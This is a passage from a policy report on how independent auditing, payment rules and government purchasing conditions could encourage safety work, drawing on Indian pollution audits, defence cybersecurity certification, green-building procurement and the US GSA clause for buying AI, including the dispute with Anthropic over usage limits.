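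Reputation is a weak safeguard if auditors' customers are the companies they audit. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its clients, but Scholl argues that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. Scholl also notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined only $745,000.

Philanthropists and AI companies fund AI evaluators. Evaluators also depend on developers for access to unreleased models, so even one that takes no fee may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided power dynamic between evaluators and developers.

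Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, require waiting periods for people moving between the auditor and the company, and make payment independent of the audit's result. Auditors would also avoid relying heavily on one client. Other professions often cap each client's share at 10 or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, which is hard to meet in a field with so few customers. An auditor with six clients paying equal fees would get almost 17% of its income from each.

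At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. The money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers or a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues did not choose among these options because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) still listed who licenses the auditors and who pays them among the questions for the next Congress.

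### A trial with pollution auditors in India

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit yearly audits since 1996. Auditors visit three times a year to measure pollutants in wastewater and chimney smoke. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

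In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, they randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool of research money, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

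Each part supported the others. If factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor would want a reputation for leniency even when the fee came from a pool. An auditor could also keep the higher fee and accept a bribe if nobody repeated the readings.

The researchers also back-checked some factories under the old system, and found that auditors had been making up results. For dust in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, but the back-checks found that only 41% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Unlike the refrigerators that bunch at the Energy Star threshold, most of these factories did not actually meet the limit.

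Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 readings in every 100 as legal. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly five in 100. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors still reported 39% of dust readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

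About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mainly because of less water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the overall reduction, and capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to about 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, a rise that could easily be due to chance.

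The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions, and the regulator's penalties help explain why. When its own inspectors found a factory at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when the reading was less than 50% over the limit, so slightly dirty factories had little reason to change even when auditors reported honestly.

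Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits. They tested all four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests the pay helped. The final survey measured the same pollutants as the audits, so it can't show whether factories shifted to other kinds of pollution.

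An AI regulator could copy most of this by assigning an accredited auditor to each developer, paying the auditor from a levy on the industry, and having another team repeat some of the tests. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as AI auditors certainly would. Random assignment would also be harder because there are few auditors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. A developer might also object to showing its secrets to an auditor it did not choose.

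Accuracy pay would be risky if the regulator copied it unchanged. A second team can sample the same chimney or run the same set of questions on a model, but it can't so easily repeat a judgement about whether managers ignore safety warnings. If pay depended only on results that a second team could reproduce, auditors would spend more time on standard tests and less on interviews, and the substitution problem would recur among the auditors. The regulator could at least limit the difference in reward by paying a fixed fee for work that depends on judgement and using accuracy pay only for repeatable tests. The multitask model suggests going further and giving the two jobs to separate teams.

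Even an honest audit is not enough without consequences for the developer. Broadband Breakfast reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

### Paying auditors to stay alert

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) finds that it does not work to pay an auditor for every unsafe company it catches. The paper models a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators, licensed firms that check whether the companies meet government safety targets. Each regulator decides whether to spend money on good detection methods. Companies see that decision and then either take safety precautions or skip them to get ahead of their competitors.

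Suppose thorough checking costs a regulator $1 million more than lax checking, and companies behave safely only if the checking is thorough. The government can offer $1.2 million per company under different rules.

| Payment rule | Thorough regulator | Lax regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Pay every regulator | Gains $0.2 million | Gains $1.2 million |
| Pay only for catching an unsafe company (bounty) | Loses $1 million | Breaks even |
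| Pay every regulator, but take the money back if it misses an unsafe company (vigilant) | Gains $0.2 million | Breaks even |

Paying every regulator changes nothing, because the lax regulator still earns more. Payment for each approval would have the same weakness, since a regulator could approve every company without checking any of them. The bounty fails because companies behave when they see a capable regulator, which then has nobody to catch and can't recover its costs. The regulator stops investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners. A bounty also gives regulators a reason to exaggerate or invent problems.

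Bova and colleagues call the rule that works "Vigilant Incentives". It pays regulators for deterrence even when there is nothing to catch, and penalizes lax regulators for what they miss. Gujarat's accuracy pay similarly rewarded auditors for correct readings, whether the factory was clean or dirty.

The model makes several strong assumptions. The government can force companies to use a regulator and eventually discovers every unsafe company that a regulator missed. Lax regulators detect nothing, while thorough ones detect 60% of unsafe behaviour in the main example. Fifty regulators and fifty AI companies learn by copying whoever does best, although the real market has far fewer leading developers. In the basic version, a disaster harms only the company that caused it.

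The discovery assumption affects the budget most. If the government instead repeated one audit in five, and this always exposed lax work, a lax regulator would keep its payment four times out of five. The payment would have to exceed $5 million, not $1 million, to make thorough checking worthwhile. Gujarat avoided this problem by letting a few back-checks determine an auditor's pay for all its audits. A government could do the same for AI auditors, and hold back part of each fee for a year or two so that it had money to reclaim.

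Even under the vigilant rule, some regulators in the model become lax. After a long period of safe behaviour by every company, a regulator can stop checking without immediately losing money. Very large payments lead regulators to keep slowing companies down even where society would gain from faster development. Bova and colleagues find that this matters much less when AI disasters would do great harm to people outside the industry.

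An insurer is in a similar position to a regulator under the vigilant rule. It collects premiums while nothing goes wrong and pays when it has underestimated a danger, so it has a reason to hire a strict auditor. But that reason applies only to losses the policy covers. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is best suited to the everyday risks of using AI systems, and governments would still have to pay for checks on catastrophic risks.

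### What would move a developer up a level

A level 2 audit has to give developers some benefit that level 1 doesn't. If a level 1 audit qualified a developer for every contract it wanted, the developer would have little reason to pay for level 2, just as few refrigerator makers go far beyond the Energy Star requirement.

The extra fee probably isn't what deters large developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the cheapest level 2 audit costs $400,000 to $700,000 more than one at level 1, which is at most 0.14% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million. Developers may worry more about what the auditor will see. The Straits Times notes that AI companies fear evaluators could take their secrets to rivals. An auditor may also find a serious problem. If a level 2 audit has a 10% chance of finding one that delays a release and costs the developer $50 million, the expected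 cost is $5 million, far more than the extra fee.

A developer that suspects it has a problem would put the chance higher, perhaps at 50%, and would need a reward of over $25 million. A voluntary scheme would therefore attract the developers with the least to hide, the same problem that makes OSHA's workplace safety programme hard to judge. Developers would have less to fear from an audit if they had time to fix problems before publication, and avoiding it would be more expensive if those that stayed at level 1 were refused the most valuable contracts.

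Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits at a specified level before buying AI for high-stakes work such as health and defence. A government could accept level 1 for a model that summarises public documents and demand level 2 for one that helps doctors choose treatments. American defence contracts already require higher tiers of cybersecurity certification for more sensitive information. According to The Decoder, Brundage also expects large businesses to make audits a condition of purchase, and insurers to demand them before covering companies that rely heavily on AI.

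Public money for level 1 audits would most help developers that are too small for Illinois's audit requirement and don't yet use outside evaluators. Without a grant of $300,000, such a developer might not get an audit.

Governments can't yet sensibly require level 3 audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages them to cut corners. Few specialists are available, so a sudden requirement would probably lead auditors to issue level 3 certificates for level 1 work. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for research and trial audits first. Even level 2 examines how a company makes decisions as well as how its models score, so each higher level allows more of the company's safety work to be rewarded.

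## Earlier contract conditions: defence cybersecurity and green buildings

The US Defense Department has tried to make its contracts depend on outside cybersecurity checks. For years it accepted contractors' own word that their computer networks were secure. It then designed a scheme with three levels of checking, but in July 2026 it suspended the outside checks, four months before they were due to become a general requirement. Californian cities had earlier set a simpler condition by requiring their own new buildings to earn a green certificate, and private developers in those cities began earning more of the certificates too. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) counts purchasing among the market forces that could encourage responsible AI development, and these two cases help show when a buyer's condition changes what suppliers do.

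### What audits found behind contractors' claims

Many defence contractors hold information that is sensitive but not classified. Since 2016 the department has required them to protect it with 110 security measures, but it had no system for checking that they did.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) began with 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen dropped out, mostly because they held no controlled unclassified information on their own networks or their contract had expired. The audit reports deficiencies at the other nine, including weak passwords, logins that needed only a password, and known but unfixed flaws. The auditors did not choose the contractors at random, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole industry.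 They also found that contracting offices did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information.

The DoD Office of Inspector General issued five audits between 2018 and 2023 on contractors' inconsistent security. In the 2022 audit, it recommended more checks, and the department's head of contracting policy objected that extending them to older contracts would be a substantial burden. The office replied that contracting officers already had the authority to demand such checks.

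Contractors, who score themselves against the 110 measures and send the result to the department, have also become less sure of their scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) describes a survey for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services. The scores were the highest yet, but only 65% of contractors were very or extremely confident that theirs was accurate, down from 89% a year earlier and 94% in 2024. Some may have been inflating their scores, or they may have learned how much an outside assessor would expect.

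### Three levels of certification

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), created in 2020, was meant to check defence contractors' cybersecurity rather than take it on trust. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) sets out what each certification level requires.

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Security measures | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
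| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | An outside assessor every three years if the information is defence-related; otherwise the contractor |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | The same 110, plus 24 against sophisticated attackers | The department's own assessors, every three years |

Contractors at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. A higher CMMC level requires better security as well as a more thorough audit, whereas the AI audit levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ only in how thorough the audit is.

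The department expected 35% of its contractors to need an outside assessment at level 2 and 2% to be able to assess themselves at that level, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). For about 200,000 contractors, that is roughly 70,000 outside assessments every three years. The scheme had 92 authorised assessment firms by December 2025, so each would need to complete about 250 assessments a year, or one every working day. GAO criticised the department for having no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials said they could waive the requirement, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the scheme.

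The assessment firms must themselves pass a level 2 assessment by the government. Shaw reports in *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting Heightening Compliance Risks* that a 2025 audit still found critical weaknesses in how the scheme authorised these firms. Contractors also choose and pay their assessors, which creates the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues removed in Gujarat.

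The outside assessments seem to find problems. In a survey reported by MeriTalk, only 63% of the contractors that had undergone one said they passed at the first attempt, although 97% had used outside help to prepare. Early applicants were probably better prepared than most, so the failure rate for all contractors might be higher.

### Cost, small firms and the suspension

The first version of the scheme had five levels. After contractors complained about its cost and complexity, the department cut the number of levels to three and allowed more self-assessment. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026) gives the timetable for the new version. Self-assessments became a contract condition on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments at level 2 were to follow a year later, then level 3 in 2027 and full implementation in 2028.

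Only the first phase has gone ahead as planned. On 13 July 2026 the department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, suspended the rest. It said in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that compliance costs were forcing innovative companies out of defence work. On 3 September it told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from both new and existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. Contractors still have to apply the 110 measures and assess themselves, and the government still does some assessments of its own. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms by late October. The suspension was still in force when a House subcommittee held a hearing on 18 November.

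The department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The Small Business Administration's estimates are much higher, at $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessor and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two kinds of firm are otherwise similar, dropping the outside assessor saves only about a third of the cost. Part of the remaining $388,600 may be for security measures that contractors have had to apply since 2016, and a firm that had really applied them would already have paid for them.

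Even the lower estimates are a lot of money for very small firms. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company told the November hearing he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, repairs and the assessment. If a firm makes a 10% profit on defence work and the certificate lasts three years, it would need about $670,000 a year in defence sales to recover $200,000, so a firm with $400,000 in sales would do better to give up the work.

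The department's evidence that firms were leaving is hard to interpret, because outside certification was not yet a general contract condition. Some firms may have left because they expected the requirement, or because a larger contractor demanded a certificate early. Others may have been unwilling to pay for the underlying security measures, and suspending the outside checks does little to keep those firms.

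Some contractors at the hearing wanted the department to narrow the requirement. The government often marks information as sensitive when it isn't, or marks a whole package because of one drawing. Every supplier that receives the information then needs the same protection. The co-owner of a machining company said this made it harder to use specialists in work such as heat treatment. Clearer marking would reduce the number of firms that need a certificate without weakening the checks on the rest. Contractors also proposed secure online workspaces, where a small supplier could use sensitive files without storing them on its own network.

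Contractors and officials also argued over whether the certificate measures security at all. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said in September that "compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment describes a company at a single moment. She added that the scheme did not cover how to protect a manufacturing line from attack. But self-assessments have the same weaknesses. The department kept the measure it had criticised and suspended the main outside check on whether contractors reported it honestly.

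### What contractors did after the suspension

The coming rule was apparently not contractors' only reason for seeking certificates, since most did not stop when the department suspended it. In a survey that summer by Redspin, which carries out CMMC assessments, 78.2% of contractors said they were continuing towards certification or already had it at level 2, while 21.9% had delayed or slowed their efforts, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026).

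This could mean that the certificate was worth having without the rule, in which case many contractors would be free riders under any scheme that paid for it. But contractors that had already spent heavily on preparation had good reason to finish, and many probably expected the requirement to return. Prime contractors, which deal directly with the government, also kept up the pressure, with only 23.3% saying they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. Redspin has an interest in demand for certificates, and companies that care about certification were probably more likely to answer its survey.

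### Punishing false claims

When there is no outside assessor, the main deterrent to lying is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its loss from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

On 3 November 2026 the aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle such a case. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) says the government accused them of claiming payment between January 2018 and October 2024 while knowing they did not meet their contracts' security requirements. They allegedly stored engineering documents with a cloud provider without ensuring it met the required standard, failed to put all the required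 protections in place, and went long periods without written security plans. The government did not allege that anyone had broken into their systems.

It was the largest cybersecurity settlement so far under a Justice Department initiative that began in 2021, and it followed a whistleblower's lawsuit, according to Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026). An insider can see things that an assessor visiting every three years would miss. But the law normally gives whistleblowers 15 to 30% of the money recovered, so they have much less incentive to report a company with small contracts. The settlement also came almost nine years after the earliest alleged false claims, and stolen designs can't be recovered.

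The Act works best when a contract contains precise promises. Prosecutors can show that a company had no security plan far more easily than they can prove that a plan was inadequate. A contractor worried about prosecution therefore has a particularly strong reason to get its documents in order, but doing so may not make its network safer.

### Whether certified contractors suffer fewer breaches

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of breaches at certified and uncertified contractors, so there is no direct evidence on whether certification prevented attacks. The department's announcement of the suspension discussed compliance costs but gave no figures on breaches.

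The department already has much of the data it would need to test whether certification reduces cyber incidents. Contractors must report these incidents, and 126 contractors reported 248 incidents between March 2015 and June 2018. The department also keeps the results of level 2 and level 3 assessments. Researchers could match the two sets of records and compare each contractor's incidents before and after certification with those of similar contractors still waiting for an assessment.

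Reported incidents alone could be misleading, because better security also helps a company notice attacks. Suppose 1,000 uncertified contractors suffer 20 breaches and notice eight, while 1,000 similar certified contractors suffer ten and notice nine. The certified group would report slightly more breaches despite having half as many. Comparisons could also be skewed because contractors with the most valuable information attract more attackers and need higher-level certificates, and because careful companies tend to get certified early.

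A fairer test would assess the contractors that are ready in random order and have the same outside team try to break into all their networks. The National Security Agency already offers contractors free automated break-in tests, and more than 500 used them in 2025. Such tests would produce results faster than waiting for real breaches. If 2% of uncertified contractors suffered a breach each year and certification halved the rate, researchers would need about 2,300 contractors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from real breaches within a year.

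### Green certificates in Californian cities

Californian cities provide better evidence on whether a public buyer can influence companies that don't sell to it. In the 2000s several began requiring their own new buildings to earn a LEED certificate. The US Green Building Council, a non-profit, runs LEED, which awards points for saving energy and water, using sustainable materials, improving indoor air and choosing a good location. The total determines whether a building is rated Certified, Silver, Gold or Platinum.

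Simcoe and Toffel's *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014) examined the effect on private builders. Cities where people care about the environment are more likely to adopt such a rule, and their private developers are more likely to build green anyway, so a simple comparison of cities would have exaggerated the effect. Simcoe and Toffel instead matched cities that had adopted a rule with cities of similar size, population and environmental attitudes that had not.

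Private developers adopted LEED more often in cities with a rule than in the matched cities, even though the rule did not apply to them. More local building professionals also became accredited in LEED. Simcoe and Toffel found effects in neighbouring cities too, which is consistent with architects and engineers using their new skills on jobs nearby.

They attribute the spread partly to the end of a deadlock. Developers hesitate to try a new standard when few local architects and contractors understand it, and those firms hesitate to learn it when few developers want it. Suppose an engineer needs three green projects a year to justify specialising, and private developers would commission two if a specialist were available. Without the city, the engineer doesn't specialise, so none of the projects are built. If the city commissions one green building a year, the engineer has enough work to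 specialise, and the two private projects can go ahead.

Matching can't rule out every hidden difference. A city might adopt a rule just as local developers are becoming interested in green building for reasons that don't show up in surveys or election results. Simcoe and Toffel also conclude that public purchasing can speed up the spread of a standard, but it's unclear how many of the private buildings would have earned a certificate a few years later anyway. Still, getting a green building earlier matters more than getting a refrigerator a few weeks earlier, because a building's basic design lasts for decades.

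### Whether certified buildings use less energy

More certificates mean lower emissions only if certified buildings save energy, and the evidence is mixed. *Do LEED-certified buildings save energy? Yes, but…* (Newsham, Mancini and Birt, 2009) compared 100 certified buildings with similar conventional ones. On average, the certified buildings used 18 to 39% less energy per unit of floor area, depending on the comparison. But 28 to 35% of them used more than their conventional counterparts, and buildings with higher certification levels did not reliably use less than those with lower ones.

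Scofield, a physicist, found a less favourable result for New York in 2013. Among 953 large office buildings, the 21 with LEED certificates used no less energy overall than the rest once he counted the fuel burned to generate their electricity. Gold buildings used about 20% less energy than other offices, but Silver and Certified ones used more.

The choice of energy measure can change which building looks more efficient. Suppose an uncertified building uses 60 units of gas and 40 of electricity, while a certified one uses 80 units of electricity and no gas. The certified building uses 20% less energy as measured at the meter. But if a power station burns three units of fuel for each unit of electricity, the certified building requires 240 units of fuel and the uncertified one 180. A cleaner electricity supply would narrow or reverse that gap.

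*Does LEED Certification Save Energy?* (Clay, Severnini and Sun, 2023) studied renovated US government buildings and found no significant energy savings on average, though buildings that had earned more of their points for energy did save some. A builder can make up for a weak energy score with points for water or materials, so a city that wants to cut energy use should set a minimum energy score as well as a minimum total.

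Builders also aim for the thresholds. Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini found in 2014 that LEED buildings cluster just above the scores needed for each level, as refrigerators do at the Energy Star requirement. They concluded that the levels lead builders to add green features, but only enough to reach the next level. LEED has also usually based a new building's energy points on a computer model of the design. The city could instead hold back part of the builder's fee until a year of meter readings confirmed the saving.

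### Market share and spread

A public buyer's influence depends partly on how much of a supplier's income it provides. The Defense Department can impose an expensive condition on a company that sells mainly to the military, but a company with mostly civilian customers can leave. The Californian cities affected developers who sold them nothing, because those developers used the same architects and engineers as the cities. A government that buys only a small share of AI services could have a similar effect if its contracts supported independent testers whom other customers could then hire.

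Suppliers can also limit a contract condition to their government work. A defence contractor can keep its military files on a separate secure network and leave the rest of its business unprotected. This is cheaper and may be all the department needs, but it doesn't protect the contractor's other customers. An AI developer could likewise sell the government a specially tested version of its model. A government that also wants to protect the public would therefore have to apply its conditions to the version everyone else uses.

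Neither precedent shows that outside checks are enough on their own. Defence contractors' self-assessments proved unreliable, and outside assessors appear to catch many shortfalls, but no one has shown that fixing those shortfalls prevents breaches. Green certificates spread to private builders even though an independent body had to approve each one, so outside checking need not stop a standard from spreading. But more certificates did not necessarily mean lower energy use, because the effect depended on which points builders had chosen to earn.

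## What the US federal government and California require when they buy AI

The US government's standard contract clause for buying AI deals mainly with protecting government data and reporting changes and incidents. It doesn't require suppliers to pass a safety evaluation. California has planned to ask suppliers for signed statements about their safeguards. Both are less demanding than the outside assessments the Defense Department designed for its contractors' computer networks.

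The federal clause comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from. The Multiple Award Schedule is its largest catalogue of these contracts, so a change to the Schedule's standard terms can affect many suppliers at once.

### From the March draft to the October clause

GSA published the first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026 and gave companies two weeks to comment. FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback* quotes a consultant who, in nearly 20 years of such work, had never seen GSA introduce so large a change this way. After complaints, GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and put off adding the clause to the Schedule.

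The March draft covered AI tools that contractors used in their own work, such as coding assistants, as well as AI they sold (Mondaq, 2026). A 200-person company selling document analysis software to the Department of Veterans Affairs would have had to vouch for the developer of the underlying model, even if its only agreement with that developer was terms it had clicked to accept.

GSA issued a narrower draft on 17 June and the final clause on 28 September. It used a "class deviation", which lets it apply a new purchasing rule before completing formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October, and GSA scheduled an update for 6 November to add it to the Schedule, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments, is still to come.

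| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The contractor supplies AI or uses it in the work | A language model processes government data | The government is buying a product with a language model as a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must make the most use they can of American-controlled models | Much the same, with exceptions for open components |
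| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the "unbiased AI principles" | Contractors must ensure that models follow them | "Reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |

The "unbiased AI principles" come from a July 2025 executive order against buying models with ideological biases. They have nearly disappeared from the clause. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, welcomed the change and said it reflected how unworkable the requirement was.

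### The ban on refusals

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have barred an AI system from refusing a government request because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the model's developer. This was the provision with the most direct effect on safety. The draft would also have given the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose".

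The draft applied to the controls around a model, such as content filters, standing instructions and restrictions on use. It did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A developer could therefore have kept a model that was trained to refuse dangerous requests, but would have had to switch off a separate filter that served the same purpose, even though the filter might have been the better safeguard.

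Mondaq also saw a conflict between removing refusals and the draft's demand for truthful answers. Developers sometimes make a model decline questions in fields where it is unreliable, so a contractor that removed those refusals could have supplied false answers.

Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, lawyers at Jenner & Block, report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) that the June draft dropped both the ban and the broad licence, and let the government use the model only for the work defined in the contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also describes the narrower licence. But Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) lists the "no refusals" requirement among the remaining obligations. Pullin and colleagues are more convincing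 on this point because they compare the two drafts provision by provision.

Lawyers' accounts of the final clause don't mention the ban coming back. The clause still overrides a contractor's commercial terms where the two conflict, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes. An agency that dislikes a model's refusals can also stop using it without showing that the contractor broke any rule.

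### The dispute with Anthropic

The March draft repeated a demand that Anthropic had already refused, losing its federal business as a result. The Defense Department had wanted to be free to put Anthropic's Claude models to "all lawful use". Anthropic said in its lawsuit that the change would have eliminated its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, FedScoop reports.

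The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The administration also ordered civilian agencies to stop using Claude. GSA ended the agreement that let all three branches of government buy it, as ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) reports.

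The government has a serious argument that it, rather than the supplier, should decide which lawful missions AI serves. Suppliers don't normally make that choice for their products. Elected officials answer to Congress and the courts for surveillance and war, while a company answers to its owners. A commander can't plan an operation around software that may refuse partway through. In court, the government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

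Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. On this view, a use can be legal but unsafe, and the developer may know more than the buyer about how its model fails. Anthropic was free to turn down the contract, and the government was free to buy from someone else. It is less clear whether the government could also stop other companies from using Claude in defence work.

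The courts have so far disagreed, partly because the government acted under two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's security argument and that the ruling still stood in mid-November. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (October 2026).

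The security argument could apply to almost any developer that runs its own models, because each can change a model after selling access to it. Developers also use this ability to repair safeguards that someone has broken. GSA's clause addresses the risk by requiring notice of changes, a much smaller burden than exclusion.

In this dispute, the government penalised Anthropic for limiting how its models could be used, a kind of safety measure that the government's tests don't record. No safety test was at issue. Anthropic had let the government test its models since 2024, but this did not protect it. Other developers could reasonably conclude that such limits put federal sales at risk and that test results won't offset that risk.

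### What contractors must do now

Most of the final clause concerns data. The government owns the data its staff enter into a model and the model's output. Contractors may not use this data to train or improve models unless the contract allows it, and they must keep it separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ends. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must also disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request.

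A model that works in several steps must also give agencies a summary of the steps it records, but it need not explain its internal reasoning. An agency could learn that an AI agent searched a database and then sent an email, but not necessarily why.

Contractors must report several kinds of events. *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (Legal 500, 2026) gives most of the deadlines, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) gives the deadline for reporting weaker safeguards.

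| Event | Deadline for telling the government |
|---|---|
| The contractor plans to add or replace a model | 30 days beforehand |
| A model's developer announces that it is withdrawing the model | 5 business days after the developer's notice |
| A change weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes answers less truthful | 7 days |
| A security incident may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |
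| The contractor learns that it has materially violated the clause | 72 hours |

None of these duties requires a safety evaluation. The March draft called for contractors to make commercial efforts to check a model's output regularly against verified facts, which would have tested accuracy but not dangerous abilities. GSA has since replaced that section, on unbiased AI, with the general duty to make reasonable efforts, so the check seems to have been dropped. Will reports that contractors must still provide, on request, their methods of testing for the "unbiased AI principles", which concern political neutrality. The clause does not require similar evidence about dangerous abilities, such as whether a model would help a hacker.

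The seven-day notice is the closest the clause comes to rewarding safety work, but it could discourage testing. Suppose an update raises the share of harmful requests that a model answers from 1% to 4%. A contractor that reruns its safety tests will find the change, have to report it and possibly lose the agency's business, while one that doesn't test has nothing to report. GSA could remove the advantage of not testing by requiring contractors to repeat a specified test after every major update and submit the result.

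### Tests the government runs itself

The clause lets the government run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The March draft also required contractors to provide the means to run such tests on the system that agencies were using, which would make it harder to pass with one version and supply another. Under both drafts, the government could keep its test questions secret, so developers couldn't train on them.

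Secrecy also makes a bad test harder to challenge. Under the March draft, an agency could have suspended a model without showing the contractor what the model had got wrong. The June draft required the government to disclose its benchmarks if it cited bias as grounds for acting against a contractor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. If an agency combined its judgement of such content with safety in a single score, a developer could improve its score by pleasing officials.

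In March, GSA announced a partnership with CAISI, the federal AI testing centre that has since become CAISSI. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the centre would help GSA choose benchmarks, interpret results and try models on real federal work. GSA and the centre also planned checklists for other agencies. The partnership supports USAi, a platform where agencies experiment with different models. A GSA spokesman didn't answer questions about how the tests would be scored or whether anyone would publish the results.

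These arrangements could give agencies better evidence without making developers test more. They would affect developers only if agencies bought more from those that did well. A supplier can't aim for a better result if it doesn't know what the government tests or how the result affects sales.

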